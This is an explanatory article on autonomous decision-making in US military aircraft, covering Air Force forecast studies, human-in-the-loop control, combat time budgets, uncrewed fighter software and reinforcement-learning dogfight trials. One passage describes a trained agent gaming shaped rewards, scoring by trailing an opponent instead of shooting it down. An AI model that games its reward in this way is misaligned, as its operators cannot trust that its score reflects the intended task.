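# Autonomous decision-making in military air systems: forecasts and risks of machine-speed functions

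## What machine-speed decisions are, and which studies forecast them

Autonomous decision-making in military air systems means letting software make choices that pilots, weapons officers, planners and network defenders have so far made themselves, such as how to manoeuvre, what to attack, where to send the next aircraft and how to respond to an intruder in a network. The US Air Force has predicted this shift since at least 2009, largely because software can decide faster than people. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), signed by the service's civilian head and its senior general, predicted that by 2047 technology would cut the time for a full combat decision cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds. It also predicted that people would increasingly monitor how certain decisions were working out instead of making those decisions themselves.

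### The loop and the clock

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a theorist of war, used the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to describe the cycle a pilot repeats in combat. When an opponent starts a hard turn, for example, the pilot sees the turn, works out what it means given the speed and position of both aircraft, picks a response and moves the controls. By then the opponent has done something else, and the loop starts again. The US Air Force expected in the Flight Plan that the loop would shrink towards a "perceive and act" vector, with software doing the orienting and deciding in between.

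Machine-speed decisions happen too fast for a person to take part in each one, in anywhere from seconds down to microseconds. Fighters have relied on them for decades to stay under control. Engineers make many modern fighters aerodynamically unstable so that they turn more readily, but no pilot can observe, orient, decide and act quickly enough to keep them steady. The flight computer therefore makes constant small corrections while the pilot chooses where to go. This example comes from the US Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), a 25-year vision for remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) that replaced its earlier Flight Plan.

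The 2009 forecast of nanosecond decisions can be right about computation, or about events inside a single computer, but not about a whole loop between two aircraft, which includes observation and action. This makes it a much smaller claim about air combat than it first appears. A person needs about a fifth of a second to respond to even a simple, expected signal, and a machine on a one-microsecond cycle would complete 200,000 cycles in that time. But the machine also has to observe the other aircraft. A radar pulse travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the round trip to an aircraft 15 kilometres away takes 100 microseconds. In a nanosecond, light travels only 30 centimetres. Moving a rudder or a missile after that takes far longer still.

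### Autonomy

The flight computer in an unstable fighter is very fast, but it is not autonomous, because it does only what its engineers specified. In the US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Mica Endsley, then the service's chief scientist, distinguished automation from autonomy. Automation performs the specific actions that its designers gave it, while an autonomous system can choose its own actions towards a goal, including in situations that the designers neither programmed nor foresaw. An aircraft that follows a list of waypoints is automated. An aircraft sent to find a missile launcher in a certain valley is autonomous if it can work out another way in after it loses its data link and meets a radar that nobody knew about. Endsley acknowledged that the boundary is soft, writing that one can also think of autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation".

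Having no pilot aboard doesn't mean an aircraft makes its own decisions. When Endsley wrote, pilots on the ground controlled most of the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft by hand or from waypoint to waypoint, while crewed jets already had functions that ran without pilot input.

### Where the person stands

A person is *in the loop* when the machine needs that person's approval for each action. For example, the MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft whose crew sits in a ground station and must fire each missile.

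A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The US Air Force proposed such an arrangement in the Flight Plan, in which one pilot, with four sensor operators, would manage up to four aircraft at once during uneventful stretches of flight. The software would do most of the flying, and the pilot would step in when something changed.

*Out of the loop* means the person can neither approve the action nor stop it in time. Endsley's example was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and projects possible escape paths. At the last instant it takes control, flies the recovery, levels the wings, and returns control to the pilot.

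Endsley classed the collision system as "full autonomy", although it does only one narrow job. The label describes how little the pilot has to do with the system, not how wide a range of situations the software can handle. Much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up those two meanings. Endsley also described several steps between the extremes, in which software carries out a decision that a person has made, combines sensor data into one picture, ranks the options, or runs a whole function under supervision.

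Human control also depends on the machine's speed. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop if the machine takes ten seconds over each action, but out of it if the machine takes ten milliseconds. In the Flight Plan, the US Air Force promised both microsecond loops and people who could override the system "instantaneously", but it cannot have both for the same decision. A person can still cancel a mission or forbid a type of action beforehand, but that is a different, looser kind of control.

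Flexible autonomy is the usual answer to this problem. Werner Dahm, the US Air Force's chief scientist from 2008 to 2010, defined it in the service's *Technology Horizons* (2010) as a design in which the user sets how much control the system may take, from essentially none to nearly all, and can vary the amount. The Flight Plan describes a medium-sized uncrewed aircraft that would take off and fly to its operating area with an operator merely directing it, and that the crew would control more closely once it arrived. Commanders would set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for people. Endsley also allowed that in a few cases, when time is very short or lives are at stake, the machine may take control without waiting for the airman to offer it.

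### The main studies

Most of the detailed public forecasts come from US Air Force headquarters or the service's chief scientist, who advises on technology and does not set policy. Mark Maybury, who followed Dahm as chief scientist, led *Cyber Vision 2025* (2012), the Air Force's year-long study of computer networks. The most recent of the American documents is *The Department of the Air Force in 2050* (2024), a report to Congress from the department that oversees both the Air Force and the Space Force.

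The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, also published a summer study on autonomy in 2016, and Endsley's successor, Greg Zacharias, wrote a second *Autonomous Horizons* in 2019. NATO's Science and Technology Organization publishes a survey called *Science & Technology Trends*, and the British Ministry of Defence publishes one called *Global Strategic Trends*. Both surveys cover much more than air warfare.

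| Study | Year | Author body | Horizon | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan | 2009, superseded 2014 | US Air Force headquarters | 2047 | Decision cycles will shrink to microseconds or less, and people will move from in the loop to on it |
| Technology Horizons | 2010 | US Air Force chief scientist | 2030 | Far greater use of autonomy is the largest opportunity open to the service, if it can learn to trust such systems |
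| Cyber Vision 2025 | 2012 | US Air Force chief scientist | 2025 | Missions are at risk in cyberspace, and networks should be able to heal themselves |
| RPA Vector | 2014 | US Air Force headquarters | 2038 | Autonomy will bring critical information to decision-makers orders of magnitude faster than people can |
| Autonomous Horizons | 2015, sequel 2019 | US Air Force chief scientist | About 30 years | Autonomy will grow gradually, and most operations will still need people and machines together |
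| Summer Study on Autonomy | 2016 | Defense Science Board | No single date | Autonomy will be of great operational value, and the Pentagon should adopt it faster |
| The Department of the Air Force in 2050 | 2024 | Department of the Air Force | 2050 | In the fastest contests, AI will make crucial decisions that no person can intervene in |
| Science & Technology Trends | Editions since 2020 | NATO Science and Technology Organization | 20 years | AI and autonomy are among the technologies likely to disrupt defence |
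| Global Strategic Trends | 2024 edition | British Ministry of Defence | 2055 | Technological advance is one of several forces that will reshape security |

The forecasts have not moved steadily towards more autonomy. The 2009 plan had the machine perceive and act. The 2014 document that replaced it has the machine speed up the loop to inform a decision-maker, which is a much milder claim, and Endsley's version a year later is milder still. The 2024 report returns to decisions with "no possibility of human intervention", but it applies that phrase to areas such as cyber and electronic warfare, where events already happen too fast for people to keep up.

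### Forecasts, visions and dated targets

These documents mix forecasts, visions and dated targets, sometimes within a page. A forecast states what will be true at some date, and it can turn out false. A vision describes what would be possible or desirable. It may prove impractical, but it has not been refuted if nobody tried to carry it out. A dated target is an organisation's commitment to do something by a certain time. The organisation may miss it because of money or a change of mind, even if the technology was fine.

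The Flight Plan mostly sets targets. Its method had five steps: listing the missions that uncrewed aircraft might serve, comparing the list with known gaps in what the force could do, ranking the results, grouping the necessary technologies and policies into packages, and drawing up actions to start at once. The early targets are very specific, such as demonstrating automatic take-off and landing on the Reaper by the last quarter of fiscal year 2010. The last part of the schedule is a single block covering fiscal years 2025 to 2047, headed "Path Toward Full Autonomy", and everything in it depends on legal and policy decisions that the plan leaves to others. A sceptic would question two of the plan's ten assumptions, that industry would deliver the technology in time and that the Air Force could afford the plan's benchmarks.

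Dahm's Technology Horizons was a nine-month study that used four working groups (air, space, cyber, and the effects of each on the others) and drew on nearly 200 earlier reports and papers. Its method, "10+10", rests on a rule of thumb that a technology needs about ten years to get from a working prototype into service. The groups first projected where technologies could stand in 2020, and then asked what the Air Force could field with them by 2030. Next they worked backwards, imagining what an adversary might have in 2030 and what would counter it, then how far the necessary technologies would have to advance by 2020, and finally what research would have to begin in 2010. Dahm used two ten-year steps because he judged that a 20-year projection of technology would be far more than twice as uncertain as a 10-year one.

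Even ten-year steps were too long for cyber, so the groups cut them to five. Maybury had the same difficulty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At a Cyber Crossroads* reported that he called Cyber Vision 2025 the hardest study he had ever conducted, and noted that even 20 months is a long way to see ahead in that field. The magazine's *Building a Cyber Vision* reported that his team set goals for three successive periods up to 2025 and sorted technologies by whether the Air Force should lead, follow or just watch.

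Dahm wrote in the US Air Force's Technology Horizons that by 2030 people would have become the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes. In the introduction, he described the book as an assessment of what was "credibly achievable" and insisted that it was not a prediction. Forecasts, he wrote, usually overestimate the pace of progress, even when technology is advancing fast, and always miss some trivial event that turns out to matter. His description fits most of the book, but the 2030 claim is a forecast, since it has a date and could be wrong.

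The 2050 report describes an end state. The Department of the Air Force said it was not planning a route there from 2025, and called the rate of technological change extremely difficult, if not impossible, to predict. It worked from baseline assumptions, such as China remaining the main rival, and marked less likely developments as wildcards. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that the United States sees what new technology means for war and moves quickly to apply it. The Department put the cost of preparing the report at about $20,200, all of it staff labour. The report is best read as the considered opinion of senior officials, backed by much less work than the nine months of inquiry in 2009 and 2010.

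### What the authors wanted

These bodies write such documents partly to influence spending, and they say so. Dahm recommended that the Air Force Research Laboratory compare its projects with Technology Horizons, then redirect or end some of them to make room for new ones. The Air Force's two leaders replied in the foreword that they were already focusing a meaningful part of the laboratory's work on his list. The Flight Plan described the service's equipment proposals as competing for immediate funding and called for a coordinated publicity effort to highlight its achievements with uncrewed aircraft. RPA Vector, written when the service expected to have the smallest force in its history by 2020, argued for continued investment in autonomy as a way to keep that force affordable. In its 2050 report to Congress, which approves its funding, the Department asked for a "major and transformative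 investment" in the Space Force.

A service that predicts a technology and then pays for it can help make its own prediction come true, so a correct forecast is weaker evidence of foresight than it would be from an outsider. Accuracy was also never the main test of these studies. Dahm looked back at the six earlier ones, which began with the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán's in 1945, and did not rank them by how much they got right. He concluded that their impact had depended chiefly on how far senior leaders embraced them as a guide to research.

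Still, these studies are more than sales material, and the statements in them that weaken the case for autonomy deserve more trust than the promises around them. Dahm wanted more autonomy above almost anything else, yet he wrote that nobody had a method for certifying highly autonomous systems as safe to use. Endsley, in a document meant to promote autonomy, spent pages on how automation had made pilots slower to notice trouble and sometimes busier at the worst moments.

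## Why the studies expect decisions to pass to machines

The forecasts rest on four arguments. Machines decide faster than people, they reduce payroll, they can keep operating when jamming cuts them off from their operators, and rivals will delegate decisions to them regardless of what the United States does. These arguments support different amounts of delegation. For example, saving wages is a good reason to automate the long flight to a target area but a poor reason to let software choose the target.

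### Speed

The US Air Force's Flight Plan based its forecast of a microsecond decision loop by 2047 on growth in computing speed and capacity. The planners wrote that computers had so far supported the people in the loop but were starting to take a full part in every step. They compared the future aircraft to a chess master outplaying proficient players. Presumably they meant that a master sees a good move at a glance and can act on it almost immediately. But a master wins by choosing better moves rather than by moving sooner, and the planners wrote little about how software would come to choose well.

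Dahm gave a broader reason for his claim that people would be the weakest component in many systems by 2030. He argued in the US Air Force's Technology Horizons that natural human capacities were falling behind both the volume of data and the pace of decisions. He proposed autonomy as one remedy. The other was to strengthen people through better displays and controls, drugs or implants that improve memory and alertness, and possibly genetic modification. He was not proposing to remove people everywhere, and he expected them to keep control of strike decisions "for the foreseeable future".

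"If the human is in the loop, you will lose," Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He added that people could watch what the AI was doing but would lose if they tried to intervene.

Kendall repeated the forecast in January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that decisions would happen at machine speed and that "humans will have to oversee". CSIS's transcript, *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), gives the year for this as 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Kendall offers vision for the Air Force, Space Force of 2050* gives it as 2050, which makes more sense because he was presenting the 2050 report. He also said that he had suggested the report to a senator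 he knew from West Point and had then written it himself, with comments from a few colleagues. The 2050 report and Kendall's speeches are therefore largely one person's view, so their agreement is little extra evidence for the forecast.

### A time budget for an air fight

Simple arithmetic shows which decisions are too fast for a person. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other at 300 metres a second each, about the speed of sound at high altitude, and carry missiles that average 1,000 metres a second. These are round numbers, not the performance of any particular weapon. The aircraft close at 600 metres a second, and a missile closes on an oncoming aircraft at 1,300. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time available to decide.

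| Event | Distance | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| The two aircraft detect each other | 100 km | 167 seconds until they meet |
| They come within missile range | 40 km | 67 seconds until they meet |
| One fires at the other | 40 km | 31 seconds until the missile arrives |
| A pilot notices a missile late | 5 km | 3.8 seconds |
| The missile makes its last corrections | 260 m | 0.2 seconds |
| The missile's fuse sets off the warhead | 10 m | 8 milliseconds |
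| A jammer fakes a radar echo 150 m behind the aircraft | 150 m each way, at the speed of light | 1 microsecond of delay |

Even a person's simplest reactions are too slow for the tasks in the last three rows, and engineers gave that work to machines decades ago. Taking in a warning and choosing between responses takes several seconds, so a pilot who notices a missile late might have time for a drilled response but not a considered one. The decision to fire, the one people argue about, allows a minute or more.

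If eight aircraft approach instead of one, those 67 seconds leave the pilot about eight seconds for each, and the pilot still has to fly. Kendall made this point at CSIS too, and it is better than his point about speed. He said General Charles Brown, a former Air Force chief of staff, had told him that even the best pilots cope with a saturated situation by falling back on the few basic things they know they must do. Software doesn't have to simplify the problem like this, although it needs sensors good enough to tell the eight aircraft apart.

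Kendall also claimed that fractions of a second matter when pilots train against each other. How much they matter depends heavily on range. If one fighter fires a second before the other at 40 kilometres, both missiles are in the air for about half a minute, and the one fired first arrives about half a second earlier. To hit the opponent before he can shoot back, a pilot needs a lead longer than the missile's flight time, which is 31 seconds at 40 kilometres but only 1.5 seconds at two kilometres. Machine reactions therefore help most in a close fight. Yet the Department of the Air Force expects air combat in 2050 to take place at much longer ranges, with some anti-aircraft weapons reaching beyond 1,000 miles. At 1,000 metres a second, a missile would take about 27 minutes to fly that far.

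### When a faster decision helps

An attack on the ground involves a longer chain of steps, and a fast decision speeds up only one of them. Imagine a chain that takes 60 minutes:

- 10 minutes to collect images and send them back
- 10 minutes to identify the target
- 15 minutes to decide what to do
- 20 minutes for an aircraft to get there
- 5 minutes to check the result

If software cuts the decision from 15 minutes to three seconds, that step becomes 300 times faster, but the whole chain still takes just over 45 minutes. In general, if a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole chain becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is a quarter, so even an instant decision would make the chain only 1.33 times faster.

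Cutting the chain from 60 minutes to 45 can still be decisive if, for example, the target is a missile launcher that drives away after 50. Automating the first two steps as well would save more time. If sending the images, identifying the target and deciding took one minute altogether, the chain would take 26 minutes, most of it flying time. Keeping an aircraft nearby would then save more time than using a faster computer.

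The US Army tried a broader version of this in Project Convergence, an experiment at Yuma, Arizona, that linked machines directly to each other, used software to recognise targets and had computers generate and rank courses of action. The National Academies' *Workshop Three, Part One* records a discussion of the experiment by Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, then in charge of Air Force strategy. The experiment had shown that automation could speed things up about tenfold. The Army argued that this would give commanders more time to think, but Hinote wondered whether they would get that time and use it well. He also pointed out that if software ranks the options, someone must build the commander's intentions into it beforehand, so commanders might have to spend much of their peacetime training algorithms.

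Hinote's main objection was that people who cite Boyd's loop for its speed tend to forget its feedback. A fighter pilot acts, sees what happened and adjusts. In the 40-kilometre example, a machine with a one-microsecond loop would repeat it 31 million times before it could learn whether its missile had hit. Until then it could only update its estimates, and if it treated the lack of a result as a miss, it might fire again needlessly. Hinote suggested that it may be worth giving up some speed to gain feedback and adaptation, and that commanders might need to learn when to move slowly. He called it dangerous to assume that faster is always better, and doubted that speed was necessarily the best way to beat China.

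He did accept that, with feedback at the right level, there could be a contest in which the faster side has the advantage. The historian Richard Hallion added at the National Academies meeting that speed has different uses at different levels, since a unit that can hit its target quickly may give its superiors time to reflect. This seems right, and it considerably narrows the case for delegation. It supports fast machines at the bottom of the chain of command and slower people above them, as long as the machines don't commit those people to something before they have had time to think.

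### Manpower

Dahm argued in the US Air Force's Technology Horizons that doing the same work with fewer people would free money for everything else. Pay and benefits were taking up a growing share of the Air Force's budget at the time. This argument does not depend on machine speed, and it is strongest for slow, dull work.

Flying between a base and the area to be watched can take several hours a day. In the Flight Plan, the US Air Force expected to cut the number of operators needed for such flights by up to 40 percent. The plan to have one pilot and four sensor operators manage four aircraft would save nearly as much, 38 percent, because it uses five people instead of the eight in four separate two-person crews.

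Operators are only part of the cost. More aircraft collect more video, and in 2009 the Air Force was already short of linguists and image analysts. Much of the video was useful while the aircraft was overhead, but nobody studied it afterwards. The planners wanted software to do some of this analysis. They also expected personnel costs to move from operations, maintenance and training into design and development, where programmers would write new tactics, so part of the promised saving would be spent on software instead.

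The Space Force does not fit the manpower argument well. It already operates highly autonomous satellites and has about 10,000 uniformed members. The Department of the Air Force expects it to be several times larger by 2050, even with more AI and automation, because it will have many more satellites and weapons to run. Automation can reduce the number of people per machine without reducing the total number of people, if the service responds by buying more machines.

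### Lost links

A crew on the ground can fly an aircraft on another continent only while the link between them works. In 2009 the US Air Force's uncrewed aircraft relied almost entirely on commercial satellites. The Flight Plan acknowledges that nobody can guarantee a message will get through, and lists jamming, intrusion and physical attack among the threats to satellite links. The Department of the Air Force expects opponents in 2050 to contest every stage of gathering, moving and using information.

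Jamming is a better argument for delegation than speed, because an aircraft whose link has been cut can't get a decision from a person even when there is an hour to make one. How much authority the aircraft needs depends on what its commander wants it to do next. It could fly home, which takes little more than navigation. It could go on to attack a target that a person chose before take-off, much as cruise missiles already do. Or it could search for new targets and attack any it classified as valid. Only the last option passes the choice of target to the machine, and jamming alone doesn't justify the risk of doing that.

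Jamming can also disable an autonomous aircraft that is meant to cope with it, because the aircraft still has to know where it is and what it is looking at. The Flight Plan warned that satellite navigation signals are weak enough to jam, and that losing them could stop uncrewed aircraft from operating until they had another way to find their position.

There are ways to keep a person involved. Dahm suggested splitting the jobs of one large aircraft among several smaller ones that fly close together and communicate by laser or short radio bursts, which are harder to detect and jam than a long link. Kendall told CSIS that he saw a continuing need for crewed fighters to control uncrewed ones, partly because the link between them would be reliable. The Flight Plan favored keeping crewed aircraft in any case, because an enemy might cut the links or leaders might lack "the political will to use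 autonomous strikes".

### Rivals

In the 2050 report, the Department of the Air Force presented a choice between giving computers more authority as they improve and falling behind adversaries who adapt more quickly. It compared the first option to a supervisor giving more responsibility to an employee whose work has improved. A sensible supervisor would base that decision on the employee's work rather than on a competitor's promotions, but the warning about adversaries leaves out this condition.

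Kendall developed the argument in his book *Lethal Autonomy*, published in July 2026. An announcement from the Center for American Progress, where he is a senior fellow, describes the book as a survey of autonomous weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons [Book excerpt]*, argued that nobody can stop the development of these weapons or slow it much, because most of the underlying technology will advance for other reasons and some states and armed groups will not hesitate to use it. He had also heard representatives of several liberal democracies say publicly that they would pursue autonomous weapons for fear that less principled nations would.

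Kendall's most persuasive argument is that a ban would be hard to verify. The difference between a weapon that waits for a person and one that doesn't may be a single switch, probably a digital one. A state could sign a ban, automate everything up to that switch and secretly let the software close it. Inspectors could catch this only with detailed design information and very intrusive access, which no major power is likely to grant. Each side therefore has reason to plan as if the other has delegated the decision to software, even without evidence that it has. Instead of a ban, Kendall would rely on the existing laws of war and hold everyone responsible, from the designers and testers to the politicians who approve a weapon's use.

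The 2050 report is an American view of what China will do, and Chinese writing partly supports it. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, declared that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists use this term, often translated as "intelligentized" warfare, for a stage of war built around AI, which follows an "informationized" stage built around networks and data. Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the Chinese military, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some of its thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Their expectation closely resembles the American forecasts but doesn't independently confirm them, because Chinese strategists study American plans closely.

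Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese experts also worry about the quality of military data, the security of networks and the reliability of AI. The literature is good evidence that China wants AI in its command systems, but much weaker evidence that Chinese commanders will let those systems fire without approval. Dahm thought rivals might gain an advantage by skipping certification, but they might also field weapons that fail or hit the wrong target.

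Kendall's standard for delegation is stricter than the competitive argument suggests. In July 2026 he said that people should let AI decide whom to kill once it makes that decision better than they do, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). He added that one had to be confident of this, and that the machine should start out better than a person at their best. A ride in an AI-flown F-16 encouraged him, and he judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot flying against it, but that flight tested manoeuvring and not the choice of whom to kill. If a rival delegates before American systems meet Kendall's standard, his two positions conflict, because the competitive argument favours following at once and his standard favours waiting.

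Kendall has worked under a version of this pressure. In 1975 he was an officer in a Hawk anti-aircraft missile battery in Europe, and he told CSIS that his console had a switch marked "automatic" that would have let the system shoot down aircraft on its own. His unit never used it, even though its likely opponent was the Soviet air force. But the unit never had to fight that opponent, so its experience shows only that soldiers can leave such a capability off in peacetime.

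## Flying and air combat

In its 2009 Flight Plan, the US Air Force expected a single family of fighter-sized uncrewed aircraft, the MQ-M, to develop from the Predator and the Reaper and eventually fly most kinds of mission. Every version would use the same airframe, and ground crews would swap sensors and weapons to suit the mission. The plan called for the basic aircraft by 2020 and the two later versions by 2047, with no separate date for each.

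| Version | What the Flight Plan expected | What existed in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-Ma, about 2020 | Automatic take-off, landing and transit, and a basic "loyal wingman" that helps a crewed aircraft | Prototype wingmen that fly with crewed fighters and have taken orders from one, but none in operational service |
| MQ-Mb, no date | Several aircraft cooperating in attacks and other missions under one pilot, with refuelling in the air | Small groups in tests. The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets cannot yet refuel in the air |
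| MQ-Mc, by 2047 | Defensive air combat, strategic attack and missile defence | Uncrewed jets that have fired air-to-air missiles in tests. Missile defence is not among their announced roles |

The Air Force never built the MQ-M. In 2012 it cancelled the MQ-X, the Reaper replacement that was supposed to introduce many of the new features. In December 2020 one of its experimental aircraft, the XQ-58 Valkyrie, flew beside crewed fighters, but the Air Force had no wingman ready for a squadron that year. It now hopes to put its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft into service towards the end of the decade, about ten years after the Flight Plan's date.

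The service also moved air combat forward. Planners had put it in the last version, after ground attack and medical evacuation. But FlightGlobal (2026) reported that the mission software for the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft will initially be limited to using air-to-air weapons and exchanging orders and sensor data with crewed aircraft. Air combat may be an easier starting point for software because the sky contains fewer objects than a town does, and most of them are aircraft.

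### How an uncrewed fighter divides its decisions

Two programs and a person make the decisions for an uncrewed fighter. The flight autonomy software moves the control surfaces and the throttle. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies this software because it depends on the jet's shape, weight and engine. The mission autonomy software, which another company can write, works out how to carry out an order. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) sets out this division. The orders come from a person, usually the pilot of a crewed fighter nearby, whom the Air Force calls the "quarterback".

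Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is developing tactics for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), called the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. When a person orders a flight, the mission software commands the separate flight software to take off.

In December 2025, the US Navy tested drones' ability to follow an order to defend an area at Point Mugu, California. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), two BQM-177As, jet drones that normally serve as practice targets, flew under mission software called Hivemind, made by the American company Shield AI. The F/A-18 fighter that commanded them and the two enemy aircraft were simulated. The F/A-18 directed the drones to defend certain patrol locations, and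 they responded when the enemy aircraft tried to move in.

The Navy did not publish the software's steps, but invented numbers show how such an order could pass through the layers:

1. The pilot marks the area on a screen, sets the altitudes the drones may use and specifies which aircraft count as hostile.
2. The mission software turns the order into a patrol. Each drone flies an oval track over half the area and searches outwards.
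3. A sensor picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, heading in at 250 metres a second. It will arrive in 240 seconds.
4. The nearer drone needs 150 seconds to get into its path. The mission software therefore has 90 seconds before it must send the drone, and can use them to see whether the intruder turns away or to ask the pilot.
5. The mission software sends the flight software a heading, a speed and an altitude. The flight software moves the control surfaces to match, correcting them perhaps 50 times a second, and refuses any command that would stall the aircraft or overstress it.
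6. If the drone gets into a position to shoot, the pilot decides whether it fires.

Only the flight software here has to work faster than a person. It makes 4,500 corrections in the 90 seconds available to decide whether to send the drone. The mission software mainly frees the pilot's attention, since someone flying a fighter would struggle to do the same calculations for four drones.

### Software that can change aircraft

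The two programs can come from different companies because both follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of standard interfaces, or agreed message formats, that the US government owns. For example, the mission software might send "fly to this point at this speed", and the flight software might send back the aircraft's position, fuel and limits. If every aircraft accepts the same messages, a company can write one mission program for all of them. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reported that the consortium behind the standard also supplies reference code and a software development kit.

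The separation also makes updates easier. A new tactic changes the mission software but not the safety-critical flight software, so engineers have less to recheck before the next flight. The 2009 planners recognized this need. They complained that manufacturers' proprietary systems were holding autonomy back and called for standard interfaces that would let companies compete to supply each part, a recommendation that has held up better than their forecast dates.

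Anduril, an American defence company, tested the arrangement on 24 February 2026 with its uncrewed YFQ-44A jet. The aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of tests. Anduril then switched to its own mission software, Lattice, which repeated the tests before the aircraft landed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

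Estimates differ on how long it takes to transfer software to another aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* promises swaps "in hours rather than months", while Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that fitting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Bradley's figure is probably the better guide to a first installation. Aircraft also fly differently even when they share a message format. Software that has learned to escape missiles with a turn that one jet can hold may need retraining for a jet that would lose too much speed in the same turn.

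### How software learns to fight

Engineers can write tactics as explicit rules, but the best-known air-combat programs learned theirs through reinforcement learning. In this method a program, called an agent, tries actions and receives numerical rewards based on the results. In a dogfight simulator, the agent receives the position, speed and direction of both aircraft many times a second. A neural network converts those numbers into stick and throttle commands, and the simulator calculates what happens next. At first the agent flies almost at random and often crashes. After each batch of fights, the training algorithm alters the network to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

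The agent tries to maximise the expected value of a sum, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters a great deal in air combat. Suppose the agent makes ten decisions a second and fires a missile that hits 30 seconds, or 300 decisions, later. With γ at 0.99, the reward for the hit counts for about 5 percent of its full value in the decision to fire, compared with 74 percent at 0.999. An agent with the lower setting might learn to favour small immediate advantages over the delayed reward of a missile hit.

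An untrained agent also hits its opponent so rarely that a reward for hits alone would teach it very little. Designers therefore add small rewards for useful positions, such as getting behind the other aircraft. But an agent that earns points for every second behind its opponent may score higher by following it than by shooting it down. An agent that always fights the same opponent may also learn a trick that works against no other, so teams often train agents against copies and older versions of themselves.

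Researchers tried related methods well before the recent AI boom. In 2008 a former F-15 pilot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had software discover basic fighter manoeuvres without examples of good tactics. The experiment took place in a flight laboratory, and the published path was only a few metres across. In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014), then a US Air Force captain, used this experiment to argue that machines would inevitably outfly human pilots because they react faster and are more precise.

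Byrnes took the argument much further by imagining an uncrewed fighter, the FQ-X, that could destroy an entire enemy fleet with a few hundred cannon rounds. His forecast depended on more than superb flying, because the FQ-X also needed exotic stealth materials to get past enemy missiles and within range of its gun. He expected it to pass lessons to other aircraft almost as soon as it learned them. The Air Force currently takes a more modest approach, in which companies revise their software as airmen find its weaknesses.

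### From the simulator to a real aircraft

An agent that wins in a simulator can fail in a real jet because it has learned the simulator's physics, including the mistakes. Real control surfaces take time to move, engines take time to change thrust, and an aircraft handles differently as it burns fuel. Sensors add noise and delay. If an opponent crosses the agent's view at 15 degrees a second, for example, a reading that is a tenth of a second old is off by 1.5 degrees, which is enough to miss with a gun. An agent may also learn to flick the controls back and forth very quickly, which does no harm in a crude simulator but could overload the machinery that moves a real rudder.

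Engineers can reduce the problem by changing the simulated aircraft's weight, engine response, sensor noise and delays from one fight to the next, so that the agent cannot rely on any exact value. This tends to make the agent more robust but also more cautious, and it covers only the errors the engineers anticipated. They still have to fly the software on a real aircraft to find the rest.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the Pentagon, began only in simulation. Eight teams entered its AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Their agents flew simulated F-16s at close range with guns only. To score, an agent had to keep its opponent within one degree of its own nose at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin in the final. Its agent then won all five fights against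 an experienced F-16 pilot, who used a virtual-reality headset.

The agent had some unrealistic advantages. It always knew exactly where the pilot's aircraft was, whereas in real combat radar can lose track of an aircraft and cloud can hide it. It also favoured head-on gun attacks, which safety rules forbid in training because the aircraft could collide. If two aircraft close at 600 metres a second, they cross the whole scoring zone in about 1.3 seconds, and a person's reaction time takes up around a sixth of that. The result supports Byrnes's claim about reaction speed and precise aim, but the trial did not include missiles, uncertain identification or fights between groups, which make up much of modern air combat.

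In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School moved AI agents from simulation into a real aircraft, the X-62A. This modified two-seat F-16 can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and it carried safety pilots who could take control. The first flights went well, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulation. By September 2023, the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

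That month the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, after earlier flights against simulated opponents. DARPA reported that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a distance they would cover in just over a second. The agents had to follow training rules that they could ignore in 2020, and the safety pilots did not have to intervene during the dogfights. The agents still had one important advantage, because the X-62A had no fighter radar at the time and a data link supplied the other aircraft's position.

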